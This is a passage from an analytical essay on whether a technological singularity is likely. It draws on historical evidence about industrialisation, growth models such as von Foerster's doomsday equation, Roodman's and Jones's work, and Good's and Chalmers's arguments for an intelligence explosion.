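*Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2018) measured how similar such societies became, using data on 414 societies from 30 places around the world, from the beginnings of farming to just before the Industrial Revolution. It combined 51 variables into nine characteristics: population, territory, size of the largest town, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing, literature and money. The single scale that best captured the variation in these characteristics accounted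 for 77 per cent of it. A society that ranked high on one characteristic usually ranked high on the others.

The researchers also tested whether the pattern held across continents. They set aside one region at a time, fitted a model to the rest of the world, and used it to predict the characteristics of the missing societies. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The median score was 0.62 for the whole world, 0.91 for North America and 0.08 for Southeast Asia, where they had only eight societies to test.

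This is good evidence that societies need similar institutions as they grow, but it doesn't show that they have to grow. In most places complexity rose over the long run, with long flat periods and frequent, sometimes dramatic, falls. Turchin and colleagues suggest that it rose like a ratchet because a society that shrinks can keep its writing and money, as Italy did after the fall of Rome. But none of the nine characteristics measures machinery, and the data stop just before the Industrial Revolution, so the study can't show whether societies high on the scale were likely to industrialise.

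### Inventions made more than once

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each invented calculus. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, and asked whether inventions were inevitable.

The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He had gone further in 1961, in a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. He proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", meaning discoveries that more than one scientist makes independently, and that the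 ones made only once are what need explaining. For example, the chemist Henry Cavendish left many of his findings unpublished, and other scientists later made the same discoveries. Merton thought that a genius speeds science up by doing the work of many less talented scientists, but that they would have made the same discoveries without him.

But the people on the list, unlike Chinese and Mexican farmers, were not independent of one another. Nearly all of them worked in Europe or North America during the last few centuries. They learned from the same books and worked on the same problems, and Merton wrote that they were "responding to much the same social and intellectual forces". Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, which shows that European mathematics was advanced enough for it by the 1670s, but not that another civilisation would have developed mathematics of that kind. Lineweaver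 made a similar objection to treating dolphins as an independent case, because their large brains grew from genes they shared with us.

The list also leaves out inventions that people made only once, so we can't use it to work out what share of inventions are multiples. Even if we added them, we couldn't tell from a single origin whether an invention was extremely difficult, or was easy and spread before anyone else needed to think of it.

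Merton's condition about accumulated knowledge also matters, because a strong need isn't enough. Seventeenth-century sailors badly needed a way to find their longitude, which led scientists to study the Moon's motion. Newton could develop his theory of that motion only because he already had a theory of mechanics, and the accuracy of astronomical measurements still limited what he could do with it. Multiple discovery is therefore good evidence that a scientific culture, once it exists, will find most of what is within its reach. It is much weaker evidence about whether such a culture was likely to arise.

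### Lost skills in Tasmania

Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Mainlanders across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds of more specialised tools. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) argues that the Tasmanians lost skills because there were too few people to maintain them. At one site, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago, bone tools had disappeared.

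In Henrich's model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few people do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. A larger group is more likely to include someone who does better. The average level of skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

where *N* is the number of people learning from one another, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how widely copies vary. The number 0.577 is Euler's constant, which comes from the probability distribution that Henrich chose. Skill improves only if *N* is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577), and otherwise it declines.

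The number of learners needed rises steeply with a skill's difficulty. A skill needs about 620 learners if α is seven times β, about 1,670 if it is eight times β, and about 4,550 if it is nine times β. Henrich put the number of learners in Tasmania at around 800, so the first skill would survive there and the other two would decline. This could explain why Tasmanian stone tools improved slightly while bone tools disappeared.

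Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians dropped tools that were not worth making in their cold, wet climate. Henrich replies that the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a colder climate but still had bows, barbed spears, nets and sewn canoes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the history behind it. They say that the only things the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making are bone points, which were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making harder things, including woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters. The loss of fishing, which Henrich had called perhaps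 the most striking of all, is uncertain because the ancient fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals, as Henrich himself acknowledged.

They also object that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents. In simulations, the link between population and skill vanished when learners copied only their parents or followed the majority. But Henrich had already shown that if learners sometimes copy the best person and otherwise copy their parents, skills change more slowly but the required population stays the same. The dispute about the model therefore depends largely on whether people at least occasionally look beyond their families for the best teacher. A study in Fiji found that people there did this for fishing, growing yams and using medicinal plants, whereas studies of other societies found different habits.

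Most direct tests have gone against Henrich. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex technology, and six found no effect of population. The other two, both of peoples who produced their own food, did find one. Before joining the critique, Mark Collard led a study of this kind, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), which compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. But larger societies also have more specialists, who could produce the same result without Henrich's mechanism. The anthropologist Dwight Read has pointed to small populations that kept highly complex technology, according to *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*.

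*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports a test of the idea with paper planes. People who could study one earlier plane built planes that flew further over successive rounds, while those who could study two or four did not, possibly because they had too much to remember. But an experiment with so few planes to copy has little bearing on a population of thousands.

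Henrich's explanation of Tasmania is therefore doubtful, but the island's history is relevant even if he was wrong. Tasmanians lived in isolation from the rest of humanity for about ten thousand years, and none of them took up farming or smelted metal. They were as intelligent as any other people, so intelligent societies can last a very long time without moving towards industry.

### Why Britain industrialised

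Industrialisation began in Britain in the eighteenth century, with steam engines that pumped water out of mines and machines that spun cotton. Historians have proposed many causes, and the main explanations differ in how large a role chance plays in them.

In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen argued that British workers were expensive and coal was cheap, so machines that saved labour and burned fuel paid for themselves there and almost nowhere else. He calculated that a spinning jenny, an early machine for making several threads at once, returned about 38 per cent a year on its cost in England but only 2.5 per cent in France, and lost money in India. The first steam engines burned so much coal that they were worth running mainly at coal mines, but once people had a reason to use them, engineers kept improving them. Jane Humphries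 and Benjamin Schneider dispute his claim about wages. They found that women who spun by hand in England earned very little, which would have made a machine to replace them less attractive.

In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz compared England with the Yangtze delta, the richest part of China. He found that the two had similar living standards and markets until the late eighteenth century, and similar shortages of land. In his account, Britain escaped these shortages because it had colonies across the Atlantic and coal close to its workshops. China's coal lay mostly in the north, far from the delta, and the mines there were dry, so miners had little use for a steam pump. He estimated that by 1830 Britain would have needed about 23 million acres of extra pasture to replace its American cotton with wool. Stephen Broadberry and his colleagues later dated the start of the gap between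 Europe and China to around 1700, which makes it harder to attribute the gap to coal and cotton.

Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for his work on growth, gives culture the largest role. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), he argues that European scholars and craftsmen came to believe they could understand nature and use it to improve ordinary life. They published their findings and wrote to one another across borders, and a thinker who offended one ruler could move to another's territory. Earlier inventions had often led nowhere because people didn't know why they worked, which made them hard to improve. Bostrom cites the economist Robert Heilbroner's related observation that until about the eighteenth century hardly anyone expected the material conditions of life to change. Mokyr's critics reply that the men who built the early spinning machines used little science.

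Pomeranz's explanation leaves the most to chance, since it depends on the location of coal and the conquest of another continent. Allen's conditions could arise wherever labour is expensive and fuel is cheap, though that combination seems to have been rare. Mokyr's culture of knowledge might develop in many places, but it took thousands of years of literate civilisation to appear in Europe. The explanations are compatible. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 needed cheap coal to burn and a flooded mine to drain, and it worked because air has weight, which Europeans had demonstrated only in the previous century. If industry requires all these conditions, it is less likely to arise in any given century, but it could still be likely over many thousands of years.

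### Rome and Song China

Some writers argue that other societies came close to industrialising. In the first century AD, Hero of Alexandria described a hollow ball that spun when steam escaped from it. At Barbegal, in what is now southern France, the Romans ground flour with 16 waterwheels on one hillside.

Romans who built mills on that scale clearly wanted some machines, although historians used to say that slavery made labour too cheap for that. Even so, Rome was probably not very close to industrialising, and the larger obstacle was probably a lack of knowledge. Hero's ball produced hardly any useful power, and nobody could have gradually improved it into Newcomen's engine, which worked differently. Newcomen's engine condensed steam under a piston so that the air above pushed the piston down, which required a large, well-fitted cylinder and an understanding of air pressure.

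China under the Song dynasty (960–1279) is a better candidate. It had printing, paper money, gunpowder and the compass, and its ironworkers used coal. The historian Robert Hartwell estimated that they produced about 125,000 tons of iron in 1078, which Britain did not match until the 1790s. Another historian, Donald Wagner, argues that the tax records Hartwell used cannot support such a precise figure.

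Conquest is one explanation for what happened next. Invaders from the north-east took northern China in 1127, including much of its iron industry, and the Mongols had taken the south by 1279. But Chinese invention did not end with the Song. In 1313, under Mongol rule, Wang Zhen described a machine that spun hemp on 32 spindles and could run on water power. It later fell out of use. The historian Mark Elvin suggested that a growing population had made labour cheap and materials expensive, so machines were no longer worth building. This is Allen's argument in reverse, and it implies that a society can have much of the necessary technology for centuries without industrialising.

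Societies that almost industrialised are not clear evidence for or against a tendency to industrialise. If there were several, the path to industry was probably common, but the fact that they stopped short may mean that the last part is the hardest.

### A single case in a connected world

Farming began independently around eleven times and writing three times, but industry began only once. Industrialising may be much harder, or industry may have spread from the first society before a second could develop it independently. British machines and mechanics soon reached Belgium, France and the United States, and within about a century Japan was importing whole factories. After that, no society could industrialise without knowing that others had already done it.

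The lack of a second independent case is only weak evidence that societies are slow to industrialise. Suppose that five regions each had the same chance of industrialising on their own every year, and that the first region's methods took a century to reach the other four. If a region took 1,000 years on average to industrialise, there would be a 33 per cent chance of a second independent case within that century. If it took 10,000 years, the chance would be 4 per cent. We would therefore probably see only one case at either rate, and seeing only one raises the odds of the slower rate over the faster one by a factor of just 1.4.

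The length of the wait provides a little more evidence. States had existed for about 5,000 years when Britain industrialised. If the world had the same chance of industrialising each year throughout that time, any average wait between about 1,700 and 97,000 years would fit, meaning that the actual date would not be among the earliest or latest 5 per cent of outcomes. The chance was surely not constant, since knowledge was accumulating, and a model that let it rise would fit an even wider range of possibilities. There is also a selection effect, because people who ask why industry began live in a world where it did.

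The Americas come closest to a second test of whether intelligent societies tend to industrialise. People there were almost completely separate from Eurasia for more than 10,000 years, and they developed farming, cities and states, as well as writing in Mesoamerica. Turchin and colleagues found that their societies were less complex than those of Eurasia when Europeans arrived, but they had also started later. European conquest ended their independent development, so nobody can know whether or when they would have industrialised.

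The premise that intelligent beings sooner or later industrialise is plausible but unproven. Even the slow invention that Bostrom imagines in place of an Industrial Revolution could eventually produce engines if societies kept what they invented. If they lost skills as fast as they gained them, they could remain at the technological level of Rome or Song China indefinitely.

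## Whether growth accelerates towards a date

Societies that keep what they invent can use it to invent more. If this effect is strong enough, growth speeds up, and several writers have extended the growth curve to work out when it must end. Their dates range from 1921 to the middle of this century. The case for a singularity without a predicted date requires only that growth feeds on itself and does not level off permanently before it can produce greater-than-human intelligence.

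### How people and ideas multiplied each other

The economist Michael Kremer explained the long acceleration of human population growth in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that everyone has the same small chance of thinking of something useful. Many people can use the same idea at once, so a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. Better technology gets more food from the same land. For most of history, the extra food kept more children alive, and the population grew until people were about as poor as before. The larger population then had more ideas. On this account, a population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size.

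Kremer compared this with estimates of world population going back a million years, and found that until recent decades growth was faster when there were more people. He also used a natural experiment. The rising seas that cut off Tasmania also separated Eurasia and Africa from the Americas and Australia, and isolated Flinders Island, which lies between Tasmania and the mainland. By 1500 the largest of these regions had the densest population and the most advanced technology, and the others followed in order of size, down to Flinders Island, where people had died out. Kremer's theory requires this order, but five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

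Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, illustrates the feedback with an imaginary economy. It starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. In each generation, people invest enough to increase every input by an amount equal to that generation's output. After one generation, all four inputs have doubled. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises from 1 to 4. In the next generation, each input grows from 2 to 6 and output reaches 36. Another generation would take it to 1,764.

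If technology stayed at its original level, the same rule would give outputs of 1, 2, 4 and 8, which is ordinary exponential growth. When technology improves too, growth is superexponential, meaning the percentage growth rate rises as the economy grows.

### Why the curve reaches infinity

A simple equation for this kind of growth is

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

where *Y* is population or output, *t* is time, and *a* and *b* are constants. Dividing by *Y* gives the percentage growth rate, aY^b. If *b* is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If *b* is above zero, the rate rises with *Y*. Dividing both sides by Y^(1+b) and integrating gives

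Y^(−b) = Y₀^(−b) − abt

where Y₀ is the starting value. The right-hand side falls by the same amount every year, so it reaches zero after a finite time, and *Y* is then infinite. If the growth rate at the start is *g*, the time left is 1/(*bg*).

If *b* is 1 and growth is 2 per cent a year, infinity is 50 years away. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the one after that 6.25, so an endless series of doublings fits into 50 years. If *b* is 0.1, infinity is 500 years away at the same growth rate. The date therefore depends heavily on an exponent that people have to estimate from rough figures for ancient populations and incomes.

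No population or economy can be infinite, so the equation must fail before the date arrives, once something it leaves out becomes important, such as the length of a pregnancy or the time people need to adopt a new machine. Mathematicians call the point where the curve becomes infinite a singularity. It is easy to confuse with the technological singularity, but either could happen without the other.

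### Doomsday on Friday the 13th

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually expected crowding to slow a population down, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people are different because they can communicate, and so can work together against nature. A larger human population might then grow faster. The formula that best fitted their data was

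N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the date in years. Its typical error was about 7 per cent, over a period in which the population had grown more than tenfold.

The date had a stated error of plus or minus 5.5 years, so the particular day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. It also fell on a Friday in 2026, close to the middle of the range. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported when the paper came out that von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite.

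Because the exponent is almost exactly 1, the population in the formula doubles whenever the time left halves. The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates for the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
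| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For the first three decades, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. It fell below the prediction around 1993, according to the historian Alan MacEachern in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026). By 2025 the formula predicted 16 times the actual population.

Demographers had immediately objected that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a baby takes to develop, according to Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), which reproduces part of a news story from *Science*. The formula would have required faster doubling than that from about May 2025. Harold Dorn, a public health expert, predicted in 1962 that the forecast would set a record for how quickly events proved it unreliable, but the formula stayed within about 12 per cent of the true figure for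 more than thirty years.

### When the acceleration ended

The physicist Yakovenko repeated the exercise in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), using data from 10,000 BC to 2023. He plotted one divided by the population, which falls in a straight line if growth is hyperbolic, the case where *b* equals 1. He found such a line only from about 1700 to 2000. If extended, it reaches zero in 2030, which would mean an infinite population close to von Foerster's date, but the figures after 2000 bend away from the line.

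Before 1700, the population followed a much slower curve that would have reached infinity around the year 3130. Yakovenko finds that the speed of growth roughly quadrupled around 1693, where the two curves cross, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels. Von Foerster and his colleagues had claimed that Charlemagne could have used their equation to predict doomsday to within 300 years. But on Yakovenko's figures, anyone who extended the existing curve in 1690 would have put the date 1,100 years too late.

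Yakovenko forecasts that the population, instead of becoming infinite, will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. This already looks doubtful, because the population was around 8.3 billion in October 2026, according to DeGeurin (2026) in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. The excess is small, though, and Yakovenko fitted his curve to World Bank figures, which run slightly below those of the United Nations. The fall is harder to believe. The population would have to shrink by more than 1 per cent a year for 32 years, and the forecast shows this because he chose a formula that is nearly symmetrical about its peak. The United Nations expects the population to peak in the mid-2080s.

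As the date approached, *Science* published *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark* (2026), a reflection by the economist Javier Birchenall. In a passage quoted by Slashdot, he calls the equation's failure "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replies that Birchenall overlooked the joke. Rocha had discussed von Foerster's paper with him, and von Foerster wanted to show that extending a fixed trend was hopeless and that people should control their numbers before nature did. His paper ended by proposing a "people-stat", a sort of thermostat for population, which would have to cut the birth rate to about half its level then.

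The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. No world authority imposed this decline, and Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. Birchenall and Rocha can both be right. The growth of the preceding centuries was exceptional, and it ended because people changed how they lived, a change that no curve fitted to earlier behaviour could have included.

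### Roodman's explosion

Output may have kept accelerating even after population growth slowed, so Roodman studied gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. His figures, in 1990 prices, begin at 1.6 billion dollars in 10,000 BC, which is 4 million people living on 400 dollars each, and end at 73.6 trillion dollars in 2019. The early figures are mostly population guesses multiplied by a subsistence income.

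Von Foerster's formula gives a single smooth curve, but plagues, wars and lucky inventions push real economies off it. Roodman added random shocks to the growth equation, using mathematics developed for pricing financial options, and fitted the result to his data. He could then simulate thousands of alternative histories. In some, the economy exploded before 3000 BC, and in others it still had not by AD 5000. He had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not certain.

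It made almost no difference. In the fitted model's projections from 2019, the chance that output never explodes was 1 in 10⁶⁹, and the median date of the explosion was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. Roodman writes that if the model were true, an explosion before 2100 would be "all but inevitable".

He does not believe this literally. He tested the model by fitting it to the data before a given date and comparing its simulations with what came next. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least nine-tenths of the simulations, so the model did not account for anything as sudden as the Industrial Revolution. The four figures since 1990 were all low compared with the simulations. For about fifty years the world economy has grown more slowly and steadily than the model implies.

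Roodman also notes that the equation leaves out the time new ideas take to spread and the natural resources an economy uses up. Even a short delay in the spread of ideas prevents output from becoming infinite, although it could still become enormous. When he added natural resources to a simpler model without random shocks, output shot up and then collapsed as the resources ran out. That model leaves out the possibility that people who see a shortage coming will change what they do. He concludes that the human economy is unstable over the long run and could soar or plunge. If there is another explosion, he thinks AI is the most plausible cause.

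The figure of 1 in 10⁶⁹ is therefore close to meaningless as a measure of confidence. It assumes that the equation will continue to hold, and Roodman says that his ranges do not cover doubt about this. Even a 1 per cent chance that the equation fails would be 10⁶⁷ times larger than the calculated chance. His study better supports the modest conclusion that half a century of steady growth does not show that acceleration is over. Over twelve thousand years, growth has sped up by far more than it has slowed down, and past slowdowns ended in new bursts of innovation.

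### When people stop multiplying

In Kremer's loop, more output leads to more people. This link broke when richer families began to have fewer children. World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half. For a time, countries could make up for this by educating more people and employing a larger share of them in research. But each new idea has also come to require more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, estimated that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

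One of those colleagues, Charles Jones, worked out what would happen if the population shrank for good. In the simplest version of his model, from *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of people, and income per person rises with knowledge. Suppose that growth starts at 2 per cent a year and the population falls by 1 per cent a year. The growth rate then also falls by 1 per cent a year, from 2 per cent to 1.98, then 1.96. Over all future time, income per person rises only by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If ideas become harder to find at roughly the rate that Bloom and his colleagues estimated, it less than doubles. Jones calls this outcome the "empty planet", in which living standards level off while the population gradually vanishes.

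Jones's model casts doubt even on the claim that the singularity will happen eventually, because research could effectively cease without any catastrophe or ban. In the example, all the research people would ever do equals what today's researchers would do in 100 years if their numbers stayed constant. A technology that needed more research than that would never arrive.

Hanson expects innovation to almost stop while the world's population and economy shrink, perhaps for several generations, and to resume when groups that still have large families have become numerous. One of his examples is the Amish, a traditional Christian community in North America. There are about 400,000 of them, and their numbers double roughly every 20 years. At that rate they would reach 8 billion in a little under three centuries. Nobody knows whether such a group would keep its birth rate as it grew, or take up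 research that its present members mostly avoid. Still, the empty planet depends on everyone everywhere having too few children forever, and Hanson's argument shows that this assumption is weak, because even a small group that had enough children to sustain itself would eventually make up most of the population.

Machines could also replace the missing people. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this point in *1960* (2019), an essay on von Foerster's curve. In the old loop, more wealth led to more births and so to more researchers, and growth stopped accelerating when wealth no longer led to more births. If AI can do research, people can pay for more researchers directly, without waiting twenty years for a child to grow up. The loop would then run again, at a speed that depended on how much each round of research improved the next generation of machines.

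This reply answers Jones only if AI becomes able to do research before the human effort runs out. Jones and Alexander largely agree on the mechanism and describe the same equation, but Alexander adds AI as a new source of researchers. The undated claim still holds if such AI arrives in time, or if Hanson's high-fertility groups keep research going long enough to produce it.

### Kurzweil's law and Modis's reply

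In his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns", Kurzweil traced how much calculation a fixed sum of money could buy through five technologies: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. By his figures, this amount doubled every three years at the beginning of the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by the end. He inferred that the rate of exponential growth was growing exponentially, because people use each generation of computers to design the next and spend more on computers as they become useful. His law does not depend on population. He predicted that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000.

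A quantity of this kind becomes huge very quickly but is finite on every date, so Kurzweil's law doesn't contain a mathematical singularity. To get a date, he had to choose a threshold. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he chose the year in which the machine intelligence created annually would be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time of writing, and calculated that this would be 2045. He also chose how to convert computing power into intelligence.

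He also argued that the pattern goes back to the origin of life. He took 15 lists of important events, from the first cells to the personal computer, and plotted the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened. On logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lay close to a straight line, and the gaps between events shrank towards the present.

Much of this data came from Modis, a physicist by training, who rejected Kurzweil's use of it. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006) he argued that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever. The number of rabbits in a field and the sales of a new product follow an S-shaped curve, which begins almost exponentially, is steepest in the middle, and then flattens. He fitted such a curve to his milestones and found that the rate of change had peaked around the end of the twentieth century. The S-shaped curve put the next comparable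 milestone in the 2030s, whereas an exponential curve put more than one before 2020. Modis also warned that the choice of milestones was subjective.

That warning seriously weakens Kurzweil's chart as evidence. People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. Suppose a historian lists one important event from about 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps shrink towards the present and make a straight line on Kurzweil's axes, even if change has been steady. A historian who chose events the same way in 1900 would have found them speeding up towards 1900.

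The figures for computing do not have this defect, and the disagreement about them is over when the curve flattens. Kurzweil expected a new technology to take over whenever an old one reached its limits, whereas Modis thought the whole succession would follow one large S-curve. Past data cannot easily settle which is right, because the early part of an S-curve looks almost the same whether its ceiling is ten times higher than today's level or a million times higher. For the undated claim, the height of the ceiling matters more than whether there is one. Even if Modis is right about the shape of the curve, the singularity could still happen if growth levels off above the point where people can build greater-than-human minds.

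### Comparing the dates

Predictions of this kind are older than computers. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams wrote *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, which compared thought to a substance that changes phase, like ice melting into water. He assumed that the length of each phase, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. He dated the mechanical phase from 1600 to 1900. The square root of 300 is about 17, so the next phase, the electrical, would end in 1917. A last, "ethereal" phase of about four years would then bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase had lasted a century longer, the same calculation would put that limit at about 2025.

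The dates Adams's rule gives depend on the unit of time. The mechanical phase lasted 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so counting in months would end the electrical phase after 60 months, in 1905.

Modern forecasters mostly ask people instead of extending a curve. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction, when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens within the century. It published the answers in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

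| Forecast | What would happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1909 | Thought reaches the limit of its possibilities | 1921, or about 2025 |
| Von Foerster, 1960 | The formula for population reaches infinity | Late 2026, ± 5.5 years |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence appears | 2005 to 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A computer can pass for a person in conversation, his test of human-level intelligence | 2029 |
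| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity, by his threshold | 2045 |
| Roodman, 2020 | The formula for world output reaches infinity | 2047, ± 16 years |
| Experts, 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in all mainly non-physical work | 2050 (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047 (median) |

Several dates fall in the late 2040s, but they refer to different events. Roodman's equation breaks down in 2047, which is also the year the superforecasters give for machines becoming better than most professionals at office work. The 2026 question most closely resembles Kurzweil's prediction for 2029, and the panel's date is about two decades later than his. The panel's medians also assume that the milestone arrives before 2100, so a real chance that it doesn't would make the overall median later. If the medians are right, though, machines able to do research would arrive more than thirty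 years before the United Nations expects the world's population to peak, and Jones's brake would come too late to matter.

Vinge's range has four years left. Adams's first date failed, and so did von Foerster's formula from 1960, although the 5.5-year margin around its date has not yet passed. The rules behind both dates have failed too, since nobody can now maintain that each phase of thought lasts the square root of the previous one's length, or that the human population always grows faster as it gets larger. The second failure matters more to the argument because it shows that a real feedback can stop within a generation after lasting for centuries. People ended this one without a catastrophe and mostly without intending to.

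If a predicted date passes without a singularity, one could still happen later, but a reasonable person should become a little less confident that it ever will. Suppose someone gives an 80 per cent chance to a singularity within the next century, equally likely in any year, and a 20 per cent chance to its never happening. If fifty years pass without one, half of the 80 per cent is ruled out. That leaves 40 per cent for a singularity and 20 per cent for none, so the chance that it will ever happen falls to 40 out of 60, or 67 per cent. If the same 80 per cent were spread over ten thousand years, fifty years without a singularity would barely change it.

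## Whether AI that improves AI must run away

AI that can do research can also work on improving AI. Each improvement would supply more or better machine researchers, which could make the next improvement sooner, so progress would speed up without adding people. Most arguments for a singularity depend on this loop.

### From Good to Chalmers

In his 1965 article, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design even better ones. He concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

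That is too quick. A machine might be able to improve on its own design only slightly, and its successor might manage less. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, wrote out the missing steps. He uses "AI" for machines at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

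1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon" means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest in continuing. Chalmers kept the definition narrow because the conclusion would be almost trivial if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity.

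He gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it. And engineers should be able to produce intelligence, since blind evolution did, though that argument is weaker if evolution needed enormous luck.

The second premise requires a method of building AI that people can extend. Software and machine learning can usually be extended, but copying a brain can't, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Someone who rejects this premise must hold that humans are already about as intelligent as anything can be, or that people can build minds up to their own level and no further. Chalmers finds neither very plausible, and thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the limit of intelligence recently.

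The third premise is Good's argument, which depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the gains instead halved with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, the machines would improve for ever, but their total improvement would approach a limit of about 21 per cent.

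Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis. His example is that Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person would have designed nothing important, seemingly because of a relatively small difference in design ability. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Both objections are fair, so the third premise still needs to be tested with measurements.

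### When each improvement pays for the next

Economists already had a model of how research effort turns into better technology. In a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied it to a world in which AI does all the research on AI. Both later joined Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, who use the equation

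dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

where *A* is the efficiency of AI software and *E* is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ measures how much is gained from more effort, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling its efficiency doubles the number of machine researchers, so *E* is proportional to *A*. The percentage growth rate of *A* is then

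cA^(λ−β)

where *c* is a constant. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as efficiency rises. Dividing λ by β gives the returns parameter, *r*, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency more than pays for the next one.

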